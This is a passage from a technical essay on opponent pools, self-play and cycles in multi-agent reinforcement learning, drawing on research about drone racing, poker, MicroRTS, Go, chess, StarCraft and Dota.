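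Old versions of a single agent may also be too similar to one another to prepare it for unfamiliar opponents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) addressed this in a drone-racing system by adding other policies to the opponent pool. The learner's opponents came from about 55 stored versions of itself 75% of the time, with the newest about 37 times as likely to be chosen as the oldest. Otherwise they came from a fixed set of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly as fast as possible and ignored other drones. The other 16 were saved at various stages of training from four agents that had learned by racing one another.

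In 64,000 simulated races between four drones, agents trained only against past versions of themselves completed about 80% of the course on average and took 5.06 seconds per lap. Agents that also trained against the fixed policies completed more of the course and took 4.96 seconds per lap. Adding the fixed policies therefore seems to have improved both safety and speed.

But the racers in this test came from the same five training methods that the study compared, including the two that had supplied the fixed policies. Agents trained with those policies had therefore already met reckless opponents like these. When four copies of the same agent raced each other, completion rates were about 90% whether or not the agent had trained with the fixed policies, so that training brought no clear gain. It did help when the researchers raced up to eight copies at once, twice as many drones as in training.

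The agents that had learned together had narrow experience. They almost never collided when racing their usual partners, because each had settled into a path that suited the others, but when copies of one agent raced each other, the completion rate fell to about 60%.

Geles and colleagues also raced the agents trained with the fixed policies against a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-against-one races, the agent always completed the course, while the pilot completed 53% of it on average. This is good evidence that the agents could cope with one human, but agents trained only on their own history did not fly a matching set of races, so the contribution of the fixed policies to the result is unknown.

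A pool can also include weak opponents on purpose, so that the agent learns to win more from them. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent this way by adding hand-written weak players and old versions of the agent to a league of its best past versions. They also gave the agent a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc Hold'em, a very small poker game, it won about 1 big blind (the standard unit of betting) per hand against the weak players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only in the league. The results were similar against weak players not met in training.

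When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from the agent, its winnings fell by about half, to roughly the level of the league-only agent. Hiding information that an agent has learned to rely on can harm it in other ways, but the result suggests that a varied pool helped little until the agent could tell its opponents apart. ROA-Star's estimates of the opponent's strategy may have helped for a similar reason.

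### Why scripted opponents are a poor test

Patwa's win rates against the Smart and Greedy scripts are a reasonable measure of progress at the card game, but they can't show which training method produced an agent that is harder to exploit. A script is rarely close to the best possible opponent, so an agent that beats it may still be easy to exploit. Adding more scripts broadens the test but doesn't remove this limit.

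Such tests can mislead when they leave out a strong opponent. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO agent to play MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game used in research competitions, against scripted bots and a self-play league that used PFSP. They then tested it against twelve bots, six of which it had not met in training. It won at least 96% of decided games against nine of the twelve, including four of the six new ones. It won only 61% against agent_sota, which it had trained against, 55% against obiBotKenobi, which was new to it, and 1% against RAISocketAI, which was also new and the strongest bot in the test. Without RAISocketAI, the evaluation would not have shown that an existing bot could beat the agent almost every time.

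The researchers trained a second agent with the same amount of play, the same training bots and the same kind of league. This agent also received commands, such as to expand the economy or build a particular kind of army, which a separate part of the system chose from 192 combinations. It won 97% of decided games against obiBotKenobi and 34% against RAISocketAI.

Leenders and colleagues attribute the improvement to training with commands, which made a single network practise many ways of playing. AlphaStar's human plans served a similar purpose. Adapting to the opponent during a game doesn't explain the improvement, because the agent did about as well when it kept one suitable combination throughout. The size of the gain is uncertain, since each agent had only one training run and all the test games took place on a map used in training. RAISocketAI, which had not been trained to exploit the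 better agent, still won about two-thirds of the decided games against it.

### Self-play between language models

Language models can also learn by playing against themselves, although the "game" is often artificial. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model sets tasks as a challenger and answers them as a solver. Both roles use the same current weights, without any stored versions. This uses no compute on games against weak opponents, but nothing in the opponent's role preserves tasks that the challenger has stopped setting.

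*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) trains one copy of a model to distinguish real responses from those written by another copy, which is trained to make its own look real. As the imitations improve, the difference shrinks and the first copy has less to learn from. The method therefore also compares the current model with responses from the initial model. These provide a fixed reference point for progress, somewhat like one frozen opponent, but they can't preserve skills that the model acquired later in training.

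*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) shows that forgetting can have little to do with the choice of opponent. The study trained models to resist harmful requests, either together with an attacker that was also learning or by training the defender alone. In tests of general ability, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, followed all the instructions in 63% of prompts before training and 44% after either kind of training. Its scores on knowledge tests hardly changed.

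Whether the model was asked to write out its reasoning before responding mattered much more. When it trained against the attacker without doing so, it still followed instructions in 62% of prompts. When it did reason first, adding supervised training on example responses brought the score back up to 55% with a learning attacker and 54% without one. A larger model showed the same pattern, with smaller losses. These scores measure general ability, so they don't show which kind of training made the models harder to attack.

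To find out whether a pool helps here, researchers would need to train the same model with and without stored attackers, then test it against old attackers and new ones trained to defeat it. The Core War experiment varied the number of past champions, but only among programs written by a language model, so it provides little evidence about what such a model would remember if its own weights were changing.

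## Why some games need more varied opponents than others

AlphaZero trained only against its current version, OpenAI Five also trained against a pool of its old versions, and AlphaStar trained in a league with exploiters. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes the main explanation for why some systems seem to need more varied opponents than others. It argues that in the games people like to play, many strategies of middling skill counter one another, but few of the strongest do. A learner would then need varied opponents mainly while it is mediocre.

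### The spinning top

A strategy here is a complete plan, with a move for every position that could arise. Tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 plans that differ in how they play. Czarnecki and colleagues picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much the strategies at that height form cycles.

The spinning top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to all the others. It widens in the middle, where players have developed a style but can't yet counter every other style. It narrows again towards the Nash equilibrium, because strong players can cope with most styles and their results depend mainly on skill. Czarnecki and colleagues think people keep playing games with this shape because there is more than one good way to play and because practice helps, which it doesn't in a single round of rock-paper-scissors.

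If games have this shape, how varied a learner's opponents need to be depends on where it starts. A program that searches ahead, or that begins by imitating people, starts higher up and avoids much of the wide middle, so a small pool of opponents, or no pool, might be enough.

### A cycle of 2^1000 strategies

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that very long cycles exist in a large class of games. The proof constructs players that cooperate to produce whatever result the mathematician wants:

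1. Each strategy has a number, which it spells out through its opening moves. These moves must leave both a win and a loss possible.
2. Each strategy reads its opponent's number from the opponent's moves, then looks up the pair in a table of results fixed in advance.
3. The strategy that the table lists as the loser gives the game away.

If each player can send n bits in this way, the table can hold 2^n strategies with any pattern of wins and losses. The strategies form one long cycle if each beats all those with lower numbers, except that number 1 beats the last. Then 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, and so on up to the last, which loses to 1.

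In Go, the players leave the centre empty and each fill one half of the board, which has 180 points, in an order that encodes a number. There are 180! possible orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits. After 360 moves the board looks the same whatever the numbers were, and it is Black's turn. A table sets which number beats which. If Black's number loses, Black resigns. Otherwise Black plays in the centre, which takes White's last liberty and captures all 180 white stones. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, or about 10^301.

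Ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota 2 allow at least 36,000 bits of information, counting one bit per action at 60 actions per second. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first move decides the game.

The strategies in the proof fill half the Go board in a coded order, which nobody would do in a real game. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the thick middle of the spinning top. They conclude from the proof that a team can't create useful variety just by training some agents to lose to others, because there are too many ways to lose from which the opponent learns nothing.

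The proof shows that cycles exist, but not that they become rare among strong players, as the spinning-top shape requires. The same table could hold a perfect ranking instead of a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues also calculated how many tic-tac-toe strategies could signal in this way if every player had to look a certain number of moves ahead. The number fell rapidly as players looked further, because a player that must take any win it sees has less freedom to signal. That fits a narrowing top, but the calculation gives only a minimum length for the longest cycle, and that minimum could fall without the cycles getting shorter.

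### Why covering a layer forces progress

Czarnecki and colleagues first simplify the spinning top into layers to connect its shape with training. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a fixed-size pool of strategies and, at each step, replaces one with a new strategy that beats the entire pool.

The new strategy must beat the strongest member of the pool, so it can't come from a lower layer than that member. If the pool contains every strategy in that layer, the new strategy must come from a higher one, because otherwise it would have to beat itself. A pool large enough to hold every strategy in a layer can therefore stay in that layer for only a limited number of steps.

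Suppose a layer has seven strategies in a circle, each of which beats the three behind it and loses to the three ahead. If the pool holds strategies 1, 2 and 3, strategy 4 beats them all and replaces 1, then strategy 5 replaces 2, and the pool goes round the circle forever. A pool of four can't cycle this way because each strategy beats only three others in the layer, so none can beat the whole pool. The next strategy has to come from a higher layer. The theorem guarantees this with a pool of seven, which is safe but larger than necessary. Playing only against the current version is the same as using a pool of one, which is sure to work only if every layer contains a single strategy.

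Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory can't use the theorem to determine how large its pool should be. The laboratory would have to work through the entire game tree to measure the largest layer, and it could then calculate perfect play directly.

### Nash clustering

Strategies in real games rarely fall into such neat layers, because a weak strategy sometimes beats a strong one. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore use a looser method called *Nash clustering*. They calculate the Nash equilibrium of all the strategies and put every strategy that has a nonzero probability in it into the first cluster. Then they remove that cluster and repeat the process on the remaining strategies until none are left. If there are several equilibria, they take the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. The size of each cluster gives the width of the spinning top at that height.

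The table shows a game with five strategies. Each entry is the row player's result, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| | Ace | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rock | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paper | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Novice | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Ace beats everyone, so it forms the first cluster alone. Without Ace, the equilibrium is an equal mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors. Novice beats Rock but loses to the other two, so it averages −1/3 against this mixture and gets no weight. The clusters have one, three and one members, which gives the shape of a small spinning top. Under strict layering, Novice's single win over Rock would put it in the same layer as Rock, Paper and Scissors.

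Similarly, if the pool includes a complete cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the pool belongs to a higher cluster. A strategy that beats every member of a cluster also beats the cluster's equilibrium mixture. No strategy from a lower cluster can do that, because those strategies were still available when the mixture was calculated, and no available strategy can beat an equilibrium. In the table, only Ace beats all three of Rock, Paper and Scissors. If the pool held only Rock, Novice could count as an improvement, and training would move to a lower cluster.

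### Experiments with sampled players

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games. Eight were small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and the ninth was StarCraft II. For each board game, they generated 2,000 players from search programs with different depths and random seeds, some of which tried to lose. They removed players with identical results, which left about 1,000 per game. Every pair played twice, with each player moving first once. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at moderate strength and smaller at both ends.

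The shape did not appear in games that theorists had designed for study. One such game is Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their units among several fields and each tries to outnumber the other on as many fields as possible. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing as players got stronger, because the best way to play is to choose unpredictably among many different divisions.

The researchers then simulated training using the tables of results. They filled a pool with the weakest players. At each step they replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the pool on average. They deliberately chose improvements poorly to offset the large number of strong players in the sample, which would otherwise make progress look too easy.

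| Game | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the real games | Cycles among weak or middling players | Reaches the best players once the pool passes a critical size |
| Disc game, an artificial game made entirely of cycles | Cycles | Still cycles at every size tested |
| Elo game, in which a single rating decides every result | Reaches the best player, even with a pool of one | Reaches the best player |

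The simulations support the link between pool size and cycling, but they can't test forgetting because no network learns. Each step selects a finished player from a list, and that player never loses a skill. Yet forgetting was OpenAI's stated reason for keeping old versions, and AlphaStar's short experiments gave much clearer evidence of forgetting than of cycling. The critical sizes are also not estimates for real training, because a learner would probably improve by more than the smallest step available.

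The evidence for the shape itself is weaker, because the way the researchers chose players could have produced part of it. Of the 2,000 players, 900 tried to lose, which guaranteed that the spinning top would have a bottom. Many search players used their random seed only when the search didn't reach the end of the game. In small games, the deepest searches could reach the end, so they probably produced many identical players, and removing the duplicates would shrink the strongest group.

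A further doubt comes from an appendix to the paper, where Czarnecki and colleagues drew imaginary players' skill levels from a bell curve and added random noise to each pairing. These games also produced a spinning top, because most players had middling skill and players of similar skill easily form cycles by chance. The researchers present this as a simple model of real games, but it also means that a top can appear merely because a sample contains more average players than very good or very bad ones.

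The StarCraft players were the 900 or so members of AlphaStar's league, so they aren't independent evidence for an explanation of AlphaStar's training. According to the supplement, they show the shape of AlphaStar's league, which may differ from that of StarCraft. The league trained later agents to beat the early ones, but the early ones never trained against their successors. This made the sample narrow at the bottom, even though none of the agents tried to lose.

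### Chess between people

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, studied human games using records from two online chess servers with over a billion games between them. They sampled 120,000 games a month from the larger server, Lichess. In every year from 2013 to 2020, the largest clusters and the most three-way cycles occurred between Elo ratings of about 1300 and 1700. In simulated training on these data, pools of 50 or more reached the strongest strategies.

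However, Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players by rating, treated each group as one strategy, and averaged the results between groups. An attacking player and a defensive player with the same rating therefore counted as the same strategy, and the averages hid any cycle between their styles.

Noise could also produce false cycles. A 10-point rating difference predicts a score of only 51.4%, and it takes thousands of games to tell that reliably from an even match. Yet when counting cycles, the researchers counted every average above zero as a win, however small. When two groups had no games against each other, they used the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions can't form a cycle. Missing matchups were probably most common at the lowest and highest ratings, which have the fewest players. The peak at 1300 to 1700 may therefore be partly due to most players being in that range, which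 provided enough real data for cycles to show.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) avoided the averaging by comparing individual players, using 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated players and 1.7 million StarCraft tournament games. The method breaks a table of results into components, at most one of which is transitive, and examines the largest. For pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, that component was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even for pairs who had played more than 200 games.

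This fits the idea that strong players need more variety in StarCraft than in chess. But the method can miss smaller cycles, and people who play each other 80 times are an unusual sample. The StarCraft figures also combined each player's results with all three races, which could hide cycles between races.

### What else separates the three systems

Czarnecki and colleagues place AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and other systems on a drawing of the top to show which part each had to cross. They inferred these positions from each team's methods, assuming that games have this shape and that the teams built nearly the best agents possible. They placed AlphaStar in a wide region because it used a league, so its position can't also be evidence for why it needed one.

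The systems also differed in several other ways that could account for their training methods.

| | AlphaZero | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | None | Most of the map | Most of the map |
| Moves | In turn | At the same time | At the same time |
| Search during play | Yes | No | No |
| Starting point | Random network | Random network | Imitation of human games |
| Opponents in training | Current version | Current version, plus old versions in 20% of games | League with exploiters |
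| Hardest published test | Adversaries trained against similar Go programs | Four days of public games | 90 anonymous games |

The spinning top hypothesis doesn't fit the starting points of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar well. OpenAI Five began with a random network and no search, so it should have had to cross the whole middle of the top. AlphaStar began with imitation networks that already played better than most people, so it should have needed less variety, yet DeepMind used far more varied opponents than OpenAI did. The hypothesis could still hold if StarCraft's top is wider than Dota's, or if OpenAI Five got the variety it needed from random heroes, but it predicted neither.

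Hidden information may explain more. In a finite game where players take turns and see everything, a classic result guarantees that some fixed strategy at least breaks even against any opponent when each side plays both colours. The equilibrium therefore needs no mixing of strategies. In StarCraft, players often have to commit to a plan before they know their opponent's. For instance, a quick attack may beat a player who invests everything in the economy but lose to one who builds early defences. But building those defences may leave a player too poor to keep up with one who invests only in the economy. Scouting weakens this cycle but may not remove it. Berner and colleagues also associate cyclic strategies with hidden information and simultaneous moves.

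The experiments with sampled players fit this account about as well as they fit the spinning top. All eight board games had open information and alternating moves. Blotto has simultaneous moves, and in Kuhn poker, a tiny card game with a hidden card, the clusters also grew with strength. StarCraft was the only game with hidden information that showed a spinning top, and its players came from AlphaStar's league. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to sample players from popular games with hidden information without relying on a training run.

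Hidden information can't be the whole explanation, since programs can also form cycles in games where everything is visible. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports a cycle among three successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. One version beat a second in 62% of games, and the second beat a third in 54%. The remaining result is misprinted, but presumably the third beat the first in 63%. Each pair played at least 100 games, too few to distinguish 54% from an even match, so the cycle might be due to chance.

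Li and colleagues then trained JiangJun, a program that kept a pool of opponents and chose among them according to the pool's Nash equilibrium. JiangJun also searched ahead, like the AlphaZero-style program, and beat that program in 85% of games. The team then trained an opponent to exploit each program. These opponents won 25.5% of games against the AlphaZero-style program and 8.4% against JiangJun. The pool therefore seems to have helped even though the program searched ahead and the game hid no information. But JiangJun was also the stronger player, which alone would make it harder to beat, and the low win rates suggest that neither opponent came close to a true best response.

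The absence of obvious cycles in AlphaZero's training could have a simpler cause. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, show that very similar players usually form a clear ranking, even in a game full of cycles. They describe each player by a list of traits and assume that small changes in these traits change results smoothly. Among players close to a point z, the advantage of x over y is

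f(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + h(x, y)

where r is a local rating and h is everything the ratings miss, including cycles. If the players become half as different from one another, the typical rating gap halves, but the cyclic part falls to a quarter or less. Ratings therefore dominate when the players are similar enough. The exception is near an equilibrium where small changes bring no immediate advantage, since the rating gaps then vanish too and cycles can survive.

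Successive versions of one network are often similar, so a tournament among them may look transitive because none of them plays very differently from the others. This may also partly explain why AlphaStar's main agents formed so few cycles compared with its exploiters. The theory may apply less well to Go programs, because a small change in a network can change a decisive move. Still, it is a reason to compare very different players before concluding that a game has few cycles.

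The last row of the table, which records how hard people looked for weaknesses, matters for the same reason. Nobody has put the three systems through the same test. We know which opponents each team used but not which ones each system needed. Like KataGo, a replica of AlphaZero has lost to a trained adversary. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and others beat the replica in 90% of games when it played without search and in 65% when it used 800 simulations per move. They estimate that with this much search the replica was at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

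### Whether KataGo counts against a narrow top

Wang and colleagues present the cycle between KataGo, human amateurs and the adversary as evidence against the claim that Go becomes more transitive as players improve. Under strict layering, a cycle can't extend across layers, so KataGo, the amateurs and the novice-level adversary must all belong to the same layer. That layer would span almost the whole range of human skill, and a pool large enough to cover it would be impossible to build.

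Nash clustering gives much the same result if these are the only players. Suppose KataGo always beats the amateur, the amateur always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games. The equilibrium uses KataGo and the adversary 34% of the time each and the amateur 32%, so all three form one cluster. Adding a repaired KataGo that beats all three creates a new cluster above them. But when someone trains a new adversary that beats the repaired version and loses to amateurs, the repaired version becomes part of another cycle.

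Go may still have a narrow top, because it has a perfect strategy and players close to it may form few cycles. The adversary shows that KataGo was not that close, even though it was far stronger than any human. The usual measures of strength, such as Elo ratings and wins against professionals, are therefore poor guides to how close a program is to perfect play.

The result is a bigger problem for the spinning top as an explanation of AlphaZero's success without a pool. According to that explanation, search raised AlphaZero to a skill level where it needed little variety in its opponents. KataGo used the same kind of search and became just as dominant over ordinary opponents, but a novice's strategy could still beat it. A program can evidently reach superhuman strength against ordinary play while still in the wide part of the top, as long as its usual opponents don't use the strategies that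 would beat it.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since changing the type of network did not remove it. They suggest that a program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking has little incentive to explore, and can settle on a method of judging groups that fails on rings. Their nine rounds of attack and defence added more varied opponents, but only after KataGo had finished its ordinary training. A stronger test would be to train a Go program alongside exploiters from the start, as AlphaStar's main agents were, and then have new adversaries attack the final version.

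## What target the training pursued

AlphaStar's agents received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues did not discount wins that came late in a game, so that the reward would reflect the true goal of winning. But this reward alone doesn't determine what counts as playing well, because an agent's score also depends on whom it plays. An agent that opens every game with a cannon rush, for example, beats opponents who neglect scouting and loses to those who don't. Most remedies for cycling and forgetting change the choice of opponents and keep the reward for winning the same. The *effective target*, meaning what the whole procedure pushes towards, therefore depends on both the reward and the opponents.

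### A win against whom

Balduzzi and colleagues formalise this by describing a game as a function φ(v, w), which gives the result for player v against player w and is positive if v tends to win. The v that maximises φ is only defined once w is fixed. Every possible v then has a score that a learning algorithm can try to increase, so each choice of w defines a separate objective.

In a transitive game, the choice of opponent hardly matters, because the highest-rated player is the best response to everybody. "Play to win" is therefore a definite objective even if no opponent is specified. In rock-paper-scissors, the ranking of moves depends on the opponent, since paper is best and scissors worst against rock, but scissors is best and rock worst against paper.

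Self-play uses the learner's current version as w, so the objective changes every time the learner does. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that learning algorithms are already very good at optimizing the objective they are given, but that in games with many agents it is often unclear which objective to give them.

### Endless improvement on a disc

Their simplest example is the *disc game*. Each player is a point on a disc, which has a radius of 1 in what follows, and the result is

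φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This equals v's distance from the centre, times w's distance, times the sine of the angle from v to w. Player v therefore beats any w less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The direction from the centre is like a style of play, and the distance is how heavily the player commits to that style. A player at the centre draws with everyone, which makes the centre the Nash equilibrium. Any other player's exploitability equals its distance from the centre.

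If self-play starts at (1, 0) and always moves to the best response, it goes to (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and back to (1, 0), and each new player beats the last by one point. No rating could rise at every step, because the player at (1, 0) would need a higher rating after four steps than it started with.

A learner that moves gradually does no better. Let it start 0.1 from the centre and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that most improves its result against its current version:

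new v = v + 0.1 × (v₂, −v₁)

Each step turns the learner by 5.7 degrees and moves it 0.5% further from the centre. After about 460 steps and seven circuits, it reaches the edge, where it keeps circling. Every new version beats the one before by 0.1 times the square of the old version's distance from the centre, yet the learner's exploitability has risen from 0.1 to 1 by the time it reaches the edge.

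Adding a little skill to the game can change this. Suppose each player also has a rating of −0.05 times its squared distance from the centre, and the difference in ratings counts towards the result. Skill is then worth at most 0.05 points, compared with up to a whole point for style. Yet the gradual learner now spirals inwards, halving its distance from the centre about every 140 steps. A learner at the edge that jumps straight to the best response makes no such progress, because the best response to an opponent on the edge is still on the edge. Whether self-play makes progress can therefore depend on how the learner updates as well as on the game.

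### What each fix asks of the learner

The disc game also shows how much the choice of opponents matters when the reward stays the same. Suppose the learner is at (1, 0) and its pool holds four past versions, one at each of the four points the best responses visited.

| Rule | What the learner has to do | Where this leads in the disc game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Beat its current version | Round the edge |
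| AlphaGo Zero's gate | Beat the last champion by a clear margin | Round the edge, since every best response passes |
| FSP | Do well on average against its past versions | Nowhere, since every player averages 0 against these four |
| PFSP, favouring hard opponents | Improve its worst results against known opponents | To the centre |
| Main exploiter | Beat the current main agent | To the edge, a quarter turn clockwise from the main agent |
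| League exploiter | Beat everyone in the league | To a spot that beats everyone, if the league has left one open |

In this game, playing a mixture of opponents is the same as playing one opponent at their average position. The four past versions average to the centre, and every player draws against the centre, so the learner gains nothing by moving under fictitious self-play. It can stay at the edge with an exploitability of 1. This is consistent with Robinson's theorem because the even mixture of past versions is unexploitable, although the single network that a laboratory would want to use is still as exploitable as before.

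PFSP does give the learner an incentive to move. At (1, 0), the learner always beats the version at (0, 1), always loses to the one at (0, −1) and draws with the other two. If a draw counts as a 50% win rate, the weighting (1 − x)² gives two-thirds of the games to the opponent that always wins. Moving straight inwards is the quickest way to lose less heavily to that opponent. Moving round the edge would also help, but the learner would then start losing to one of the two versions it now draws with.

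However, PFSP can only choose opponents already in its pool. If the version at (0, −1) is removed, the same rule pushes the learner back out towards (1, 0), where it beats or draws with the three remaining versions but would lose to the missing one by a full point. The missing version is the best response to (1, 0), so a main exploiter would search for it. In the disc game, at least, the exploiter supplies the opponent that PFSP needs to push the learner in the right direction.

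League exploiters' choice of opponents is less distinctive than the table makes it look. They draw opponents by PFSP from the whole league, as main agents do in half their games. If the league already covers the disc evenly, they too will move to the centre. AlphaStar's league exploiters still differ from main agents because they play no self-play games and sometimes restart from the imitation network.

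### Strengths, weaknesses and the shape of a population

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to improve whole populations. They represented a population by its *gamescape*, the shape formed by the results of every possible mixture of its members. For three players in the disc game, this is the triangle between them. They proved that enlarging the gamescape to include new mixtures never lowers the population's relative performance against any other population, so they proposed that training should aim to enlarge it.

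The *rectified Nash response* trains each member that has weight in the population's Nash equilibrium only against the members it beats or draws with. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock would train against scissors but not against paper.

Place rock, scissors and paper at equal angles around the disc, each 0.5 from the centre, and let all three take one training step like the gradual learner's, but with a multiplier of 0.2 instead of 0.1:

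| Each player trains against | Area of the triangle | Exploitability of each player |
|---|---|---|
| The player it beats | Grows by 39% | Rises from 0.50 to 0.59 |
| The player that beats it | Shrinks by 31% | Falls from 0.50 to 0.42 |

Training rock against scissors moves it outwards, towards a version of rock that beats scissors more reliably, while training it against paper moves it inwards and round towards scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that training on weak points doesn't encourage variety. In their experiments with Blotto and a related game, populations trained on their strengths beat those trained against the whole Nash mixture or against all past members equally.

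The last column matters just as much, because the step that widens the population also makes each member easier to exploit. The population becomes no easier to exploit, since an even mixture of its members is still at the centre. It also gets better at punishing a weak opponent who only plays rock. But a laboratory that has to send one network to a match should prefer the step that shrinks the triangle.

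This helps to explain a disagreement about AlphaStar. In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) say that DeepMind found the opposite of what the rectified method would suggest, because overcoming weaknesses mattered more in StarCraft than amplifying strengths. This fits PFSP. But Vinyals and colleagues don't report training a league to amplify its strengths, so the claim rests on DeepMind's choice of design rather than a direct comparison.

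Perez Nieves and colleagues also describe a game in which the rectified method fails: rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that wins 0.4 points against each of the other three. Suppose the population already contains rock, paper and scissors. Rock trains against itself and scissors in equal parts. Against that mix, rock earns 0.5 points per game and the fourth move earns only 0.4, so rock doesn't change. The same happens to paper and scissors, and the fourth move, the best in the game, never enters the population. Training only on weaknesses also fails, because rock would train against paper alone, where scissors earns a full point and the fourth move only 0.4. Against all three opponents together, the old moves average 0 and the fourth averages 0.4, so a learner would find it easily.

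AlphaStar's league can combine both kinds of training by assigning them to different networks. Main agents play most of their PFSP games against opponents that beat them. A main exploiter concentrates on one group of opponents, perfects whatever works against them, and restarts before it has to fix its own weaknesses. If this division worked, exploiters should be scattered around the edge of the strategy space, with the main agents nearer the middle.

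The evidence partly supports this. Nearly all the league's rock-paper-scissors cycles involved exploiters, and Vinyals and colleagues found that exploiters quickly explored different combinations of units, whereas the main agents did not. But DeepMind never tested whether exploiters trained on their strengths, in Balduzzi's sense, would have helped the main agents more. The league also did little to stop two exploiters from discovering much the same attack, apart from restarting them from a network with varied play.

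### Low exploitability as the one target

On one view, all these systems had the same target, which was to minimize how much the best possible opponent could win, and successive fixes approximated it more closely. Fictitious self-play uses an average of past versions, PFSP focuses on the worst result against a known opponent, and exploiters search for opponents that no agent has met yet. DeepMind's experiments are consistent with this view, since adding exploiters greatly raised the relative population performance, which Vinyals and colleagues treat as a measure of exploitability.

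AlphaStar's training penalised exploiters for departing from human play, which counts against the view that its target was low exploitability. For that target, the most valuable exploiters would be those that find attacks no person has thought of, like the ring that beat KataGo, and the penalty made such attacks harder to reach. A defender of this view can reply that exploiters without human data would probably have found nothing, so a limited search was the best one available. That is a good reason for the penalty, but the training still pushed towards the narrower target of resistance to opponents who play roughly as people do.

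Low exploitability is also not enough on its own. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine a game in which a player can force a draw at any time. A player who always did so would have an exploitability of 0 but would never win a game or climb the rankings on Battle.net. DeepMind clearly wanted an agent that is hard to beat and also beats weaker players.

The target also depends on whether we measure the exploitability of a side's whole set of trained strategies or of the strategy it actually plays. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors. One side has trained all three moves, and the other has only rock. The first side therefore settles on always playing paper, which scissors beats every time. Its three moves are enough for unexploitable play, but the strategy it uses is as exploitable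 as possible.

They therefore propose *population effectivity*, the result a population can guarantee by playing its best mixture of members against an opponent that can use any strategy. By this measure, the side with all three moves scores 0, the best possible in this game. A laboratory that wants a strong population could reasonably aim for high population effectivity. However, AlphaStar's opponents met a single network at a time, and its repetitive openings on Battle.net show that variety in the league did not guarantee variety in the agent people faced.

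Both measures are hard to calculate in a large game because they require finding the best opponent. Liu and colleagues estimated the effectivity of one population in an artificial game by training opponents of increasing strength against it. The estimate fell from 0.41 with the weakest opponent to −0.12 with the strongest, although the population hadn't changed. For a simulated eleven-a-side football game, they judged that neither measure would be reliable and compared scores against built-in bots instead.

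Perez Nieves and colleagues ran a version of the test that is easier than it looks, using the table of results among 888 agents from the AlphaStar league. Several methods built populations out of mixtures of these agents. With about 50 members, the population from their own method had the lowest exploitability, and the figure was still falling towards zero. But the only opponents were mixtures of the same 888 agents, so the result doesn't show how the population would do against a newly trained attacker. A procedure that lowers exploitability within a league may not lower it in the whole game.

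### Beating strong people

OpenAI's stated goal was more practical. Berner and colleagues write that they wanted a policy that "maximizes the probability of winning the game against professional human experts". On this view, the pool of old versions served that goal because people use a wider range of strategies than the latest copy of a network does. Smaller choices reflect the same goal. When OpenAI randomised the items that heroes bought in training, it drew the added items from what people usually buy for each hero. It also opened the Arena specifically to find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could consistently exploit the program.

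This account explains why AlphaStar kept its exploiters close to human play, which the goal of low exploitability explains poorly. Vinyals and colleagues say they used human data partly to encourage robust play against what people are likely to do, and an attack that no person would try can't make the agent lose to a person. In the short experiments, the penalty for departing from human play also raised the main agents' rating by more than both kinds of exploiter did together.

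However, neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar learned from its matches with people. Their weights were fixed when OpenAI Five played professionals and when AlphaStar played people on Battle.net. AlphaZero became stronger than any human without using human games, which shows that a program can beat people without being trained specifically to beat them.

People also influenced the training through the changes engineers made to it. After a tester found a way to beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot, OpenAI increased the randomisation in its training games, and the tester began to lose. The engineers kept trying changes and judging them partly by results against people. Over months, this works rather like a second, much slower learning process in which the engineers make the updates. Success against people can therefore be the project's target even though no training run optimised for it directly.

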